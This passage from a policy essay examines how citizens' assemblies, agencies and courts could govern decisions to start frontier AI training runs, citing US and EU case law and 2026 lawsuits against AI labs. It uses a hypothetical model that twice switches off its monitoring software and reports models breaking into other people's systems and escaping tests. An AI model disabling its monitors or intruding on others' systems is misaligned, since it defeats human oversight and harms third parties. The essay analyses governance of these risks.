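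American agencies already consult the public through notice and comment. An agency publishes a proposed rule, anyone may comment in writing, and the agency must respond to the significant points before it finishes the rule. Because the process rewards good arguments, it favours organisations that can pay people to write them. The number of comments means little. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. The procedure also applies to general rules, so if the Commerce Department licensed one company's training run, it would usually not have to ask for comments.

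Companies have also run consultations. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose principles for an AI model and vote on them. Researchers removed duplicates, reworded some principles slightly and trained an experimental model on the result. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore notes that this model's answers were less biased than the standard model's in some areas, and takes this as evidence that public input can improve a product as well as legitimise it. Anthropic later used one of the public's principles to train a model it released. But a small internal team wrote the company's new constitution in January 2026, with advice from outside experts and the model itself.

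OpenAI funded ten teams, out of nearly 1,000 applicants, to prototype ways of gathering public input. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it never came close to what OpenAI's reach could support. In 2022 Meta brought nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries together online to discuss harassment in virtual reality, and it later held two smaller forums on generative AI. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* asked 1,000 Americans which AI risks they wanted researchers to measure and reduce. None of these consultations asked whether a company should train a more capable model.

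### Grading how much power citizens get

Companies and governments can call any of these exercises "democratic", so a scale of how democratic they are is useful. Ovadya and colleagues modelled theirs on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. It runs from level 0, where a company or government decides alone, to level 5, and each step passes one more role to a democratic process.

Suppose a company plans a run with ten times the computing power of its last. It pays a non-profit to choose 1,000 people by lot from 40 countries. They spend four weekends hearing from the company's engineers and their critics. The company asks them on what conditions, if any, it should go ahead. They recommend waiting until outside inspectors have seen no model escape its test environment for 90 days. The company publishes the recommendation and promises to consider it carefully.

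Citizens have informed the decision, although most of their evidence came from the company. The company chose to hold the consultation and set its rules. It will also work out what the recommendation means in practice and decide whether to follow it. This makes the consultation Level 1, and only a transfer of power could raise it, regardless of how many people took part or how good their discussion was.

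| Level | Role that passes to citizens | The same consultation at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Officers decide without it |
| 1 | Informing | Members recommend waiting, and the company interprets this as it likes |
| 2 | Setting the options | Members write a complete rule, which applies unless the company vetoes or amends it by a procedure fixed beforehand |
| 3 | Deciding | The company must follow the rule unless an agreed procedure finds it infeasible |
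| 4 | Starting the process | Every planned run above an agreed size triggers a new assembly |
| 5 | Governing the process | Citizens' bodies decide what size triggers an assembly, how it works and how to change the rules |

Moving from Level 1 to Level 2 would require little of the company but change a great deal. Officers who wanted to start early would have to use a public veto, for reasons they had committed to in advance.

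Level 3 is difficult to reach by promise alone. Ovadya and colleagues separately ask whether an authority can bind itself technically and legally. Anthropic dropped a published pledge to pause in February, and it could drop a promise to obey an assembly just as easily. A contract with an outside body or a statute would be stronger. An American statute would have to satisfy the Constitution, which requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint anyone who holds a continuing office with significant federal authority. Selection by lottery does not meet that requirement. Congress could try making each assembly temporary, or having the Commerce Secretary issue its decisions, but if the Secretary were free to refuse, the arrangement would only reach Level 2.

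The next table applies the same test to the other forms. Ovadya and colleagues suggested the grade for Anthropic's exercise, and the other grades follow from their definitions. The last row comes from *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026), which proposes a council of 100 Americans, chosen by lottery for two-year terms and briefed for three months. The council would select three model constitutions, and only companies that adopted one of them could win federal contracts.

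| Form | Who informs | Who sets the options | Who decides | Who starts it | Who governs the process | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 exercise | Citizens | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | 1 |
| Public comment on a federal rule | Anyone who writes in | Agency | Agency | Agency | Congress | 1 at most |
| Binding referendum called by a government | Campaigners on all sides | Government | Voters | Government | Government | 3 |
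| Ballot petition in California | Campaigners on all sides | Petitioners | Voters | Petitioners | State constitution, which voters can amend | 4 or 5 |
| Frazier's council | Council, with expert briefings | AI companies, researchers and petitioners | Council, for federal contracts | Two-year cycle | Government | About 4, for federal contracts only |

A high level does not guarantee a good process. Meta's Oversight Board, whose rulings on individual posts bind the company, reaches Level 4 although nobody designed it to represent the public. The Californian petition scores highest in the table but leaves out more than 99% of the people whom a catastrophe could harm. Frazier's council concerns how models behave rather than when companies may train them. Its use of government purchasing would also work for pace, since a government could refuse to buy from any company that had exceeded a citizens'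 limit. Companies willing to lose the contracts could still ignore the limit.

The grade of Landemore and Tang's assembly would depend on what labs and governments promised in advance. If they remained free to ignore its verdict, the assembly would be Level 1 despite its unusually large audience.

### Why people outside an assembly should accept its verdict

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to giving citizens' assemblies the power to decide, because she thinks everyone else would have to defer blindly to people they neither chose nor control.

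Defenders usually answer that the members are people like everyone else. Lafont replies that they stop being so. The better the discussion works, the less the members resemble the public on whose behalf they decide. Suppose that 60 of 100 members oppose a training run when they arrive. After three weeks of evidence, 25 of those 60 change their minds, and the assembly approves the run by 65 votes to 35. People who shared the view of an opponent at home did take part, but the run was approved because some of them stopped sharing it. Perhaps the evidence would have changed the opponent's mind too, but they have not heard it and cannot tell. If no member had changed position, an opinion survey would have produced the same result for much less money.

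Tang concedes part of this in a transcript published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, noting that even an assembly of 10,000 would leave most of the world uninvited. Tang calls for more venues where others can take part and share what they know. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* goes further, arguing that researchers should pay less attention to assemblies that meet briefly and more to lasting publics and how they shape collective behaviour. An assembly that dissolves after four weekends has nobody left to defend its verdict when a company or a new government wants to abandon it.

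Landemore and other supporters of lotteries reply that people already defer to politicians, who resemble them much less than a random sample does. This is true, but voters can at least choose between candidates who say beforehand what they intend to do. *Open Democracy* (2020) contains her better answer, which is to make the deference less blind by having lottery-chosen bodies work in public, take proposals from outsiders and face popular votes that challenge their decisions. Her August 2026 essay, which addresses what AI is for rather than its pace, proposes that national assemblies, and referendums where possible, inform a concluding global assembly.

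If people outside the assembly can force a vote, they no longer have to take its verdict on trust. Within one country, that largely answers Lafont's objection. But no institution can hold a worldwide referendum, and some governments would not allow a free vote on their territory, so the answer fails globally, where the all-affected principle most strongly calls for an assembly.

Landemore accepts that a global document built from unrepresentative input would have limited legitimacy. She compares it to early democratic constitutions, which men wrote without women and later generations corrected rather than annulled. The comparison suits a statement of principles, which people can amend, but it is a poor defence of a decision that lets a dangerous training run proceed, because there may be nobody left who can correct it.

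Lafont does not object to assemblies that inform a wider debate. But a purely advisory assembly on scaling would be open to Lovely's complaint that companies consult the public as a form of market research. One compromise would let an assembly halt a training run until an elected legislature voted to allow it. People outside the assembly would then have to accept only a delay, and their own representatives could overrule it. The delay would still have the drawbacks of any pause.

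### Who writes the question

Whoever commissions an assembly sets its remit. The imaginary company above asked on what conditions, if any, it should go ahead, and the words "if any" let members answer "none". Without those words, members could have spent four weekends debating safeguards for a run that most of them did not want. The commissioner may also pick the witnesses and write the briefing, which matters more when few people outside the industry understand the subject. Frazier proposes that experts from government and industry compile his council's training materials and that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre vet them.

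Landemore's August plan makes this problem worse at first. Because time may be short, she would begin with a consultation through the companies' own chatbots, which already reach hundreds of millions of people a week. She knows this is risky. The Economist compared 25 leading models with a worldwide survey of values and found that their answers were often more extreme than those of the average respondent in the 88 countries surveyed. Models could therefore skew a summary of what the world thinks. She suggests having several models argue with one another, so that there is a record of their disagreements, then adding live discussions between people, and finally holding the assemblies. Governments would provide public money and commit to act. The United Nations would convene the last stage and guarantee that technology companies did not end up owning a process they had started.

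That may be good enough for a question about what people want from AI. If the question is about pace, though, the companies running the first stage would have billions of dollars at stake in the answer. The United Nations is not a neutral funder either, since the United States and China are the two largest contributors to its regular budget, at about 22% and 20%. Giving organisers public funding in advance, with no right for the funder to alter the question, would help more than changing the convener. So would letting outsiders add a question by petition.

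The force Landemore expects her global constitution to have would also be of little use for a decision about pace, because a company can start a training run next month. She compares the constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which has gained influence over decades. Governments and companies that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or preferential supplies of chips.

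### Nobody to punish

Members of an assembly cannot lose an election or a job over their verdict, so they do not meet Bovens's last condition, that the actor may face consequences. Landemore denies that elections are the only way to hold representatives to account, and in her August plan the slower stages create an independent record against which others can check the process. Such a record allows questioning and judgement, but it puts no one at risk of a penalty.

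Assembly members face no penalty for a bad decision, but this matters less for AI scaling than for a tax or a war. Like liability, the threat of losing an election fails against an irreversible disaster, and a politician's fear of defeat mostly concerns the next few years. Assembly members also bear the risk themselves, so they have reason to count the public harm that a company leaves out of its calculations. They have no shares in the company and no donors, but they also have no reputation to protect, so a member who ignores the evidence loses nothing by it.

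Jurors are in a similar position. Courts do not punish them for an honest verdict, but a judge controls the evidence and a higher court can overturn many of their mistakes. An assembly on scaling could have similar safeguards, with penalties for organisers who rigged the lottery or companies that hid evidence. Ancient Athens, which filled most of its public offices by lot, went further. It audited officials when they left office and could fine them for misconduct.

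## The case for review by the courts

Members of a citizens' assembly lose nothing if they ignore the evidence, and a minister who ignores it may face no consequences until the next election. A court can act sooner, by making the government hand over the evidence behind a decision, explain the decision in writing and defend it against opposing lawyers. A judge can cancel the decision if the explanation is inadequate, without taking over the decision itself, so court review could accompany an expert agency or an assembly with legal powers.

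Judicial review is a court's power to examine whether a government decision was lawful and reasoned. It does not cover company officers' decisions to start a training run, so courts can intervene only if someone sues, claiming that the officers broke an existing law. Several states and non-profits filed such suits in 2026. If Congress gave an agency power over training runs, courts could review the agency's decisions.

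### What courts can add

Courts are good at getting agencies to explain their decisions. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo 2025) draws on the law governing expert agencies to argue that procedure can partly make up for a judge's ignorance of the subject. A judge who cannot tell whether a decision was correct can still check that the agency considered all the evidence and gave its true reasons, rather than excuses it thought of later. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Secretary of Commerce claimed to want a citizenship question on the census to help enforce voting rights law. The Supreme Court rejected this explanation because internal documents showed that he had wanted the question before anyone mentioned voting rights. The FRONTIER bill would give the Secretary of Commerce the power to halt a training run.

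A lawsuit also leaves a record, in which journalists, legislators and rival scientists could read much of the evidence and the arguments on both sides. When OpenAI resumed training in October, the public received only an announcement, three weeks later. A court must also answer any claimant with standing, the legal right to bring a case, whereas a legislature can ignore a small group indefinitely.

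Developers also need to be able to challenge decisions in court. In June the government forced Anthropic to suspend two models by barring foreign nationals from using them. Congress exempted export controls from ordinary judicial review in 2018, so a company that believed officials had used them to favour a rival would have to bring a constitutional claim, which is much harder to win. Officials would be even more tempted to abuse a power to stop training.

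### An order to stop a run, and a refusal to stop one

Suppose Congress has given the Secretary of Commerce the power to stop any training run that poses "an unacceptable risk of catastrophe". Three months into a run, the model twice switches off the software that monitors it. In one version, the Secretary orders the company to stop, and the company sues. In the other, the Secretary refuses a non-profit's request for such an order, and the non-profit sues. Assume for now that a court will hear both lawsuits.

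Procedural review concerns how the Secretary reached the decision, such as whether the company had a chance to respond. Substantive review concerns the decision itself, including whether the statute allows it and whether a reasonable official could have made it on that evidence. The duty to give reasons belongs partly to both, because a judge who examines the reasoning closely soon ends up examining the decision itself.

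The leading case on the reasons an agency must give for its decisions is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The Reagan administration had cancelled a rule requiring new cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts. The road safety agency explained that carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of cars and that drivers could detach most of these belts, so the rule might save few lives. The Supreme Court unanimously found this explanation inadequate because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. An agency's explanation fails if it ignores an important part of the problem, contradicts the evidence or relies on factors that Congress did not want the agency to consider.

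The judge might therefore set aside the Secretary's order if it did not explain why training could not safely continue with the model cut off from outside networks. The judge might set aside the refusal if the Secretary had ignored the two incidents, or had declined to act because the company's success would help the stock market, a factor the statute does not mention. The judge could reach either conclusion without deciding how dangerous the model is. But the Secretary could then make the same decision again with better reasons.

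*Vermont Yankee v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978) limits the procedures that judges can require of agencies. The Atomic Energy Commission had held a hearing on the environmental effects of nuclear waste, but did not let opponents cross-examine its experts. An appeals court thought the subject was too important to be decided without cross-examination. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that judges may enforce procedures found in the Constitution, a statute or the agency's own rules, but may not add others because they think them wise.

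Neither the company nor the non-profit could get a judge to order cross-examination of the Secretary's scientists unless Congress had provided for it. Constitutional due process would give the company some protection, because the order restricts its use of its own property. The non-profit would have no such claim, since the refusal takes nothing from it. The public will have a formal part in decisions about training only if Congress writes it into the law.

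The waste dispute returned to the Supreme Court in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored waste would release no significant radiation, although no permanent store existed. The Court upheld the assumption because the Commission had openly considered the uncertainty. It wrote that judges must generally be "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

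An estimate of the chance that a half-trained model will escape is certainly at the frontier of scientific knowledge. A court would probably accept a figure of 1 in 200 from a Secretary who stopped the run, or 1 in 10 million from one who refused to stop it. Because this deference protects careless officials as well as careful ones, review is weakest on the most important question. The Secretary would still have to be open about uncertainty, and could lose the case just for concealing a much higher estimate by the department's own staff.

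Judges defer much less to agencies on what a statute means. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a challenge to a rule that made herring fishers pay for government-required observers on their boats, the Supreme Court ended courts' forty-year practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Judges must now decide for themselves what a law means, though Congress may still expressly leave a choice to an agency.

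This makes the wording of any AI law more important. The FRONTIER bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a judge would have to decide whether that covers a danger expected only in the finished model. If Congress instead authorised the Secretary to set a maximum probability of catastrophe by rule, the judge would mainly check that the Secretary stayed within that authority. Caputo says that Congress must be extremely explicit when it delegates questions of major importance, so an agency that relied on an older, general law to stop AI training would probably lose.

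*Loper Bright* could also help the non-profit. If the Secretary had refused because the department read the law as covering only released models, a judge could correct that reading. Something similar happened in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). The Environmental Protection Agency had declined to regulate greenhouse gases from cars, partly because it thought it lacked the power. The Supreme Court held that the agency had the power and had not given a lawful reason for declining to use it.

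But the non-profit would often fail before it reached any of these arguments. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from executing people with drugs that it had approved only for medical uses. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts should normally presume that they cannot review an agency's refusal to take enforcement action. Congress can overcome the presumption by telling an agency when it must act. A judge could enforce a law that says the Secretary "shall" stop any run that exceeds the limit, but usually not one that says the Secretary "may" stop it.

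### What the FRONTIER bill leaves to the courts

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce may issue provisional orders and then final orders against an imminent catastrophic risk. The Act treats the two kinds of order very differently in court.

Suppose the Secretary halts a run with a provisional order on 1 March. The company has until 11 March to ask for a hearing inside the department, conducted by the Secretary or an official the Secretary chooses. At the hearing, the Secretary must disclose the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it. If the company applies on the last day, the Secretary has until 10 April to rule. The order lapses by 15 April unless a final order has replaced it.

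During those six weeks, no court may suspend or cancel the provisional order except on a claim that the emergency powers, or the Secretary's authority under the law, violate the Constitution. Once a final order exists, the company can challenge both orders in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a timetable within ten days. The final order stays in force meanwhile unless the judge suspends it. The judge can set it aside only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, which is essentially the *State Farm* test.

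Under the bill, if the Secretary lets a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, no court ever considers whether there was good reason for it. The Secretary need not publish the order, although four congressional committees receive a copy. The company could publicise it, and the Secretary could not issue another against the same activity without materially different facts. Still, an official who wanted to delay a company by six weeks could do so without ever having to justify the order to a judge.

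amuse on X argues that even a short stop could ruin a small developer, because investors leave and engineers take other jobs before the case ends. It wants early review of any decision that halts development. The argument is weaker for the companies the bill covers, since few small firms can afford a run of more than 10^26 operations, but it will gain force as computing gets cheaper. Letting a judge suspend an order on its first day would have an obvious cost if the danger were real. A better compromise might be a confidential hearing before a judge within a week or so, with the order in force until the judge rules.

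The bill provides no comparable route for someone who thinks the Secretary should have acted. If a licensed verifier reported an imminent catastrophe and the Secretary did nothing, the verifier, the company's employees and the neighbours of its data centre would all face the presumption in *Heckler*. Only developers would have a realistic chance of suing, so a Secretary who feared losing in court would always be safer doing nothing. Requiring a written and reviewable answer to each verifier's warning would reduce the bias towards inaction. There is still time to add this requirement, as Trahan released only a summary of her revised bill on 19 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

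### Review of the Commission in Luxembourg

If the European Commission orders a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, the developer has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and can appeal that court's ruling to the Court of Justice on points of law. The order applies in the meantime unless the judges suspend it. The judges have more power over fines, which they can cancel, reduce or increase.

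European judges also avoid replacing a technical assessment with their own, but they check the evidence behind it. In *Commission v. Tetra Laval* (2005), the European Commission had blocked a merger between two packaging companies because of what it predicted the merged company would do. The Court of Justice ruled against the Commission and confirmed that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete enough to support the conclusion. Like a decision about AI scaling, the Commission's decision rested on a prediction, but there is far more experience to draw on with markets than with advanced AI.

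*Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002) is closer to a decision about catastrophic risk. The EU had banned an antibiotic in animal feed for fear that resistant bacteria would reach people, although its scientific committee had found no immediate risk. The court upheld the ban. It held that public authorities may act before science settles a question, but not on a purely hypothetical risk, and that they must explain why they depart from their scientists' advice. It also reasoned that scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for public power, because the committee has no democratic mandate. This reasoning is close to Dahl's view of guardians, and it would allow the Commission to restrict a model that its scientific panel thought tolerable.

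The public has almost no access to the EU courts. Since *Plaumann* (1963), individuals who challenge a decision addressed to someone else must show that it affects them in a way that distinguishes them from everyone else, which they cannot do when the danger is to all humanity. Member states and the European Parliament face no such test and can also sue the Commission for failing to act when the law requires it. An EU citizen worried about a model would therefore do better to persuade a government to sue than to sue in person.

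### The collider that might have destroyed the Earth

Courts have already faced a claim that a scientific project might end the world. In March 2008, Walter Wagner, a former radiation safety officer in Hawaii, and Luis Sancho, a writer living in Spain, asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. They claimed that its collisions could create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a form of matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself. Their legal argument was narrower. They argued that federal law required a study of the collider's environmental effects first because American agencies had helped to pay for it.

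In *Sancho v. Department of Energy*, Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case on 26 September 2008 without ruling on whether the Large Hadron Collider could create dangerous black holes. The United States had contributed $531 million but did not control the collider, so she held that the National Environmental Policy Act did not apply. She acknowledged that the scientific debate concerned not only physicists. The collider had circulated its first beams on 10 September, and a magnet failure nine days later shut it down for more than a year. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in August 2010, five months after high-energy collisions began. It held that Walter Wagner, one of the plaintiffs, had no standing because his fear was speculative and because the lack of an American environmental report would not have caused the destruction of the Earth.

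In 2010, Germany's Constitutional Court also rejected a complaint about the collider, because the complainant had not coherently explained how the disaster would happen. The court held that a claimant must do this however large the feared harm. This is sensible, since otherwise anyone could block a project by imagining a terrible enough result.

Eric Johnson, then a law professor at the University of North Dakota, asked in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) what a judge should have done if one of these cases had reached the merits. A judge could not check the physics, and almost every expert who could was a physicist with some stake in the project. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis also fails, because the result depends entirely on a probability that the judge cannot verify. If each of 8 billion lives is worth $10 million, a 1 in a billion chance of killing everyone has an expected cost of $80 million,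 which is small beside a machine costing billions. At 1 in 10 million, the expected cost is $8 billion.

Johnson proposed that the judge examine how far the safety assessment deserved trust. The judge can ask whether the theory behind it is settled, whether the work contains errors, and whether wishful thinking, jobs or loyalties biased the assessors. The collider's history shows what a judge might find. In 1999, physicists assessing an earlier collider dismissed the risk of black holes because making them would take far more energy. Two years later, new theories suggested that the larger collider might make one every second. The case for safety then relied on a prediction that such black holes evaporate, which nobody had observed. In 2008, a study offered a different argument, based on the survival of dense stars under bombardment by cosmic rays. Most of the people who wrote the main safety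 report that year worked for the laboratory that runs the collider.

The 2008 argument was much stronger than its predecessors, and none of this shows that the collider was dangerous, but it does affect how much confidence the reports deserved. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explained why in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). A calculation that puts the chance of disaster at 1 in a billion is right only if it is sound. If 1 in 1,000 such calculations contains a serious mistake, and the chance of disaster in those cases is 1 in 10,000, the mistakes alone contribute a risk of 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the calculated figure.

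Johnson's method would work better on AI than it did on the collider. The theory behind AI is much less settled than the physics behind the collider, since developers cannot fully explain how their own models work. OpenAI has reported that its tests missed failures, and companies choose the evaluators who judge them. A court could establish all this from documents and testimony. Without estimating the risk itself, the court could then require a developer to justify its confidence.

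### The suits of 2026

Plaintiffs have asked courts to slow AI since at least 2023, when a proposed class action sought a temporary freeze on commercial access to OpenAI's products and on their further development, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices*. In 2025 a Hawaii resident sought an order keeping ChatGPT out of the state until OpenAI could show adequate safety measures. According to the plaintiff's essay, reposted as Today Headline's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, OpenAI replied that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president. Neither plaintiff obtained a freeze. The plaintiffs in the 2026 suits have more resources and can cite real incidents.

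| Plaintiff | Defendant | Filed | What the plaintiff wants a court to forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida's attorney general | OpenAI | June | Developing new models without outside oversight |
| Eight states, in several courts | OpenAI | October | Developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they share human values |
| Four non-profits | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit | 12 November | Developing or deploying anything more capable than each company's best current model |

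California's own suit against OpenAI also concerns loss of control.

Florida's case began as a complaint that OpenAI had misrepresented ChatGPT's safety and harmed children, and the state asked for the restriction on development only in September. After that request, OpenAI told reporters that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. It resumed training on 1 October. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reported that the judge had still not ruled on Florida's request by mid-November.

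The non-profits' suit, filed in San Francisco, is the broadest. It was brought under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people challenge unlawful and unfair business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint lists five allegedly unlawful practices, including letting AI systems improve themselves and developing superintelligence. By 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

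*AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports the non-profits' claims that the companies are violating California's policy of promoting safe AI, creating a public nuisance (an unreasonable interference with public health or safety) and endangering other people's computer systems. The non-profits also cite a state law that prevents an AI developer from escaping liability by blaming the AI for acting autonomously. To argue that money could not repair the harm, they quote a stock market filing in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

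In *Sancho*, Wagner had to contradict the collider's physicists, who insisted that it was safe, whereas the AI plaintiffs can quote the defendants' own warnings. Boston 25 News reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that Amodei last year estimated a 1 in 4 chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". His estimate is harder to dismiss as speculation by outsiders, although it concerns AI as a whole over many years rather than the next training run.

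The weakest part of the suit is the step from a general danger to a specific legal wrong. California promotes safe AI through a law that requires disclosure and incident reports but does not forbid training. The plaintiffs have better evidence for the nuisance claim, because models have already broken into other people's systems. But those incidents would more naturally support an order to contain models properly than a ban on more capable ones. Lawyers in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* doubted that anyone could sue to prevent an AI catastrophe.

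Even a sympathetic judge would find a freeze difficult to run. Someone would have to define when one model is "more capable" than another, which is hard because a new model may be better at mathematics and worse at hacking. The judge would probably appoint a technical monitor and settle disputes over each new run, in effect acting as a regulator for this one case without a budget for the work. A California court could not bind competitors that the plaintiffs had not sued, including those in China. California courts may also decline a claim under this law if the requested order would make them do an agency's job or decide complex economic policy.

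In a press release carried by Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, one of the plaintiffs, says the suit asks a court to "apply existing law". This is a fair reply to the objection that judges would be making policy, as long as the order stays close to what existing law forbids. An order to contain models that break into other people's computers would meet that condition. If a court froze all progress at five companies, however, it would be deciding how much risk society should accept, a choice that Tucker and Dahl wanted elected politicians to make.

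### Secrecy, delay and the people who cannot sue

Courts can protect trade secrets by sealing documents, though this leaves the public record less complete. Military secrecy is a greater obstacle. In *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981), local groups argued that the Navy should have studied the environmental dangers of a site built to hold nuclear weapons. Because the Navy would neither confirm nor deny that it planned to keep weapons there, the Supreme Court concluded that judges could not examine whether it had obeyed the law. If the NSA reviewed AI models, as Representative Gottheimer proposes, secrecy could block outsiders' legal challenges in the same way.

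The prospect of losing in court can also change what an agency does. In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argued that hostile court review helped push the car safety agency away from writing safety rules and towards recalling defective cars, which judges rarely disturbed. Recalls are a reasonable second best for faulty brakes, but an AI agency that likewise waited for a clear failure before acting would be useless against an irreversible one. Congress could reduce this danger by requiring only a short written justification for stopping a training run, and by letting the order stand while a court considers it.

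The standing requirement may keep more people out of court than secrecy or delay. A plaintiff in a federal court must show a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent, that the defendant's conduct caused it and that a court order would help. A plaintiff can still have standing when many others face the same danger. In 2006, a federal appeals court let an environmental group challenge a rule on a chemical that damages the ozone layer, because the government's own expert put the added lifetime risk of skin cancer at about 1 in 200,000 per person. A training run with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone would expose each person to 200 times that risk. But that risk would be harder to prove, because the cancer estimate came from established models and an AI estimate would come from disputed judgement.

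State courts can be more generous than federal courts in granting standing. The San Francisco plaintiffs say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. In 2023, California's Supreme Court accepted that staff time an organisation spends responding to an unlawful practice can give it standing under the Unfair Competition Law. The following year, the US Supreme Court ruled that a group of doctors could not gain federal standing by spending money to oppose an abortion drug. The non-profits' choice of a state court may therefore matter as much as anything in their complaint.

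No such rule helps people who are not yet born, who would lose the most if a catastrophe were permanent. In *Oposa v. Factoran* (1993), the Philippine Supreme Court allowed a group of children to sue over logging licences on behalf of themselves and future generations. American federal courts have not followed it. The Constitution limits who can sue in federal court, so Congress cannot simply give everyone that right. But it could require a public official to go to court when a regulator ignores a serious warning. That official would need protection from dismissal by the president whose regulator was being sued.

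## Is "safe enough to proceed" a technical question?

American judges defer most to an agency when it makes predictions at the frontiers of science, because they regard such predictions as work for specialists. A body that finds a training run "safe enough to proceed" is making such a prediction, because it is estimating the probability that the run will end in catastrophe. It is also judging how high a probability is acceptable, and no test of the model can determine that.

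### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a successful run would be worth B to society, a catastrophe would cost L, and not running would leave everything as it is, with a value of 0. If p is the probability of catastrophe, the run has an expected value of (1 − p)B − pL. This is more than 0 when B is greater than p(B + L), so society should proceed only if

p < B / (B + L)

The fraction on the right is the acceptable-risk threshold. At any higher probability of catastrophe, the run is not worth starting.

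Two legislators can accept the same expert estimate of a 0.5% chance of catastrophe and still vote differently. One thinks a catastrophe would be 99 times as bad as success would be good, which puts the threshold for proceeding at 1%, and votes yes. The other thinks it would be 999 times as bad, which lowers the threshold to 0.1%, and votes no. On average, the first expects the run to gain half the value of a success, while the second expects it to lose four times that value. More testing would not settle their disagreement, because they already agree on the probability of catastrophe.

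They may disagree because they count different people. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord and colleagues suggest that the greatest loss from the destruction of the Earth may be all the generations who would never live. A legislator who includes those generations will put L far higher than one who counts only people alive today, and a company that counts only its own losses will put L much lower. In the earlier example, the company stood to gain 10 or lose 100, while everyone else stood to lose 10,000. The company's threshold is therefore 10/110, or about 9%, and society's is 10/10,110, or about 0.1%. Any run with a risk between those thresholds would look acceptable to the company and unacceptable to the public.

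The formula compares running now with never running at all, but usually the alternative is to wait. Suppose that a year's delay would make the run safe and keep 90% of its value. Waiting is then worth 0.9B, and running now is better only if p is below (B − 0.9B)/(B + L). With L at 99B, the threshold falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the legislator who voted yes should now vote no.

A rival can raise the threshold. Suppose that after a refusal, a careless competitor would start a similar run with a 1% chance of the same catastrophe and no benefit to this society. Suppose also that going ahead would prevent the competitor's run. With L at 999B, refusing has an expected loss of about 10B, so the threshold rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%, and the legislator who voted no should now vote yes. This reasoning is weak where it assumes that going ahead would stop the competitor, since one company's run usually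 gives others a reason to hurry. Whether a competitor would start a run and whether going ahead would stop it are factual questions, but machine learning researchers have no special skill at predicting what a rival company or government will do.

The formula also assumes that a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 1,000 lives is as bad as losing one life for certain. Many people think it is worse to risk losing everything at once, and would want a lower threshold than the formula gives.

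Expertise in ethics may not be enough to justify letting philosophers choose between 99 and 999. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, consider a similar proposal, that experts in ethics should choose the values AI systems follow. They argue that reasonable people disagree about values, and even about whether questions of value have correct answers, so nobody can justify imposing a choice by proving it right. They call this a justificatory gap, which supporters of democratic methods hope to fill by giving everyone affected a say. Steingrüber and Baum doubt that democratic methods alone are enough and lean towards combining them with expert judgement. For a risk threshold, philosophers could point out whom a proposed figure ignores, and elected representatives could choose the figure.

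The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that a majority of the national security experts surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate to keep pursuing global AI leadership. By the formula, anyone whose estimate is above their own tolerance should want to stop. The survey covered only 111 professionals, according to the institute's *AI and the Future of National Security*, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI, supported the work. But it still shows that people can estimate the risk separately from deciding how much risk they would tolerate.

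### How much evidence is enough

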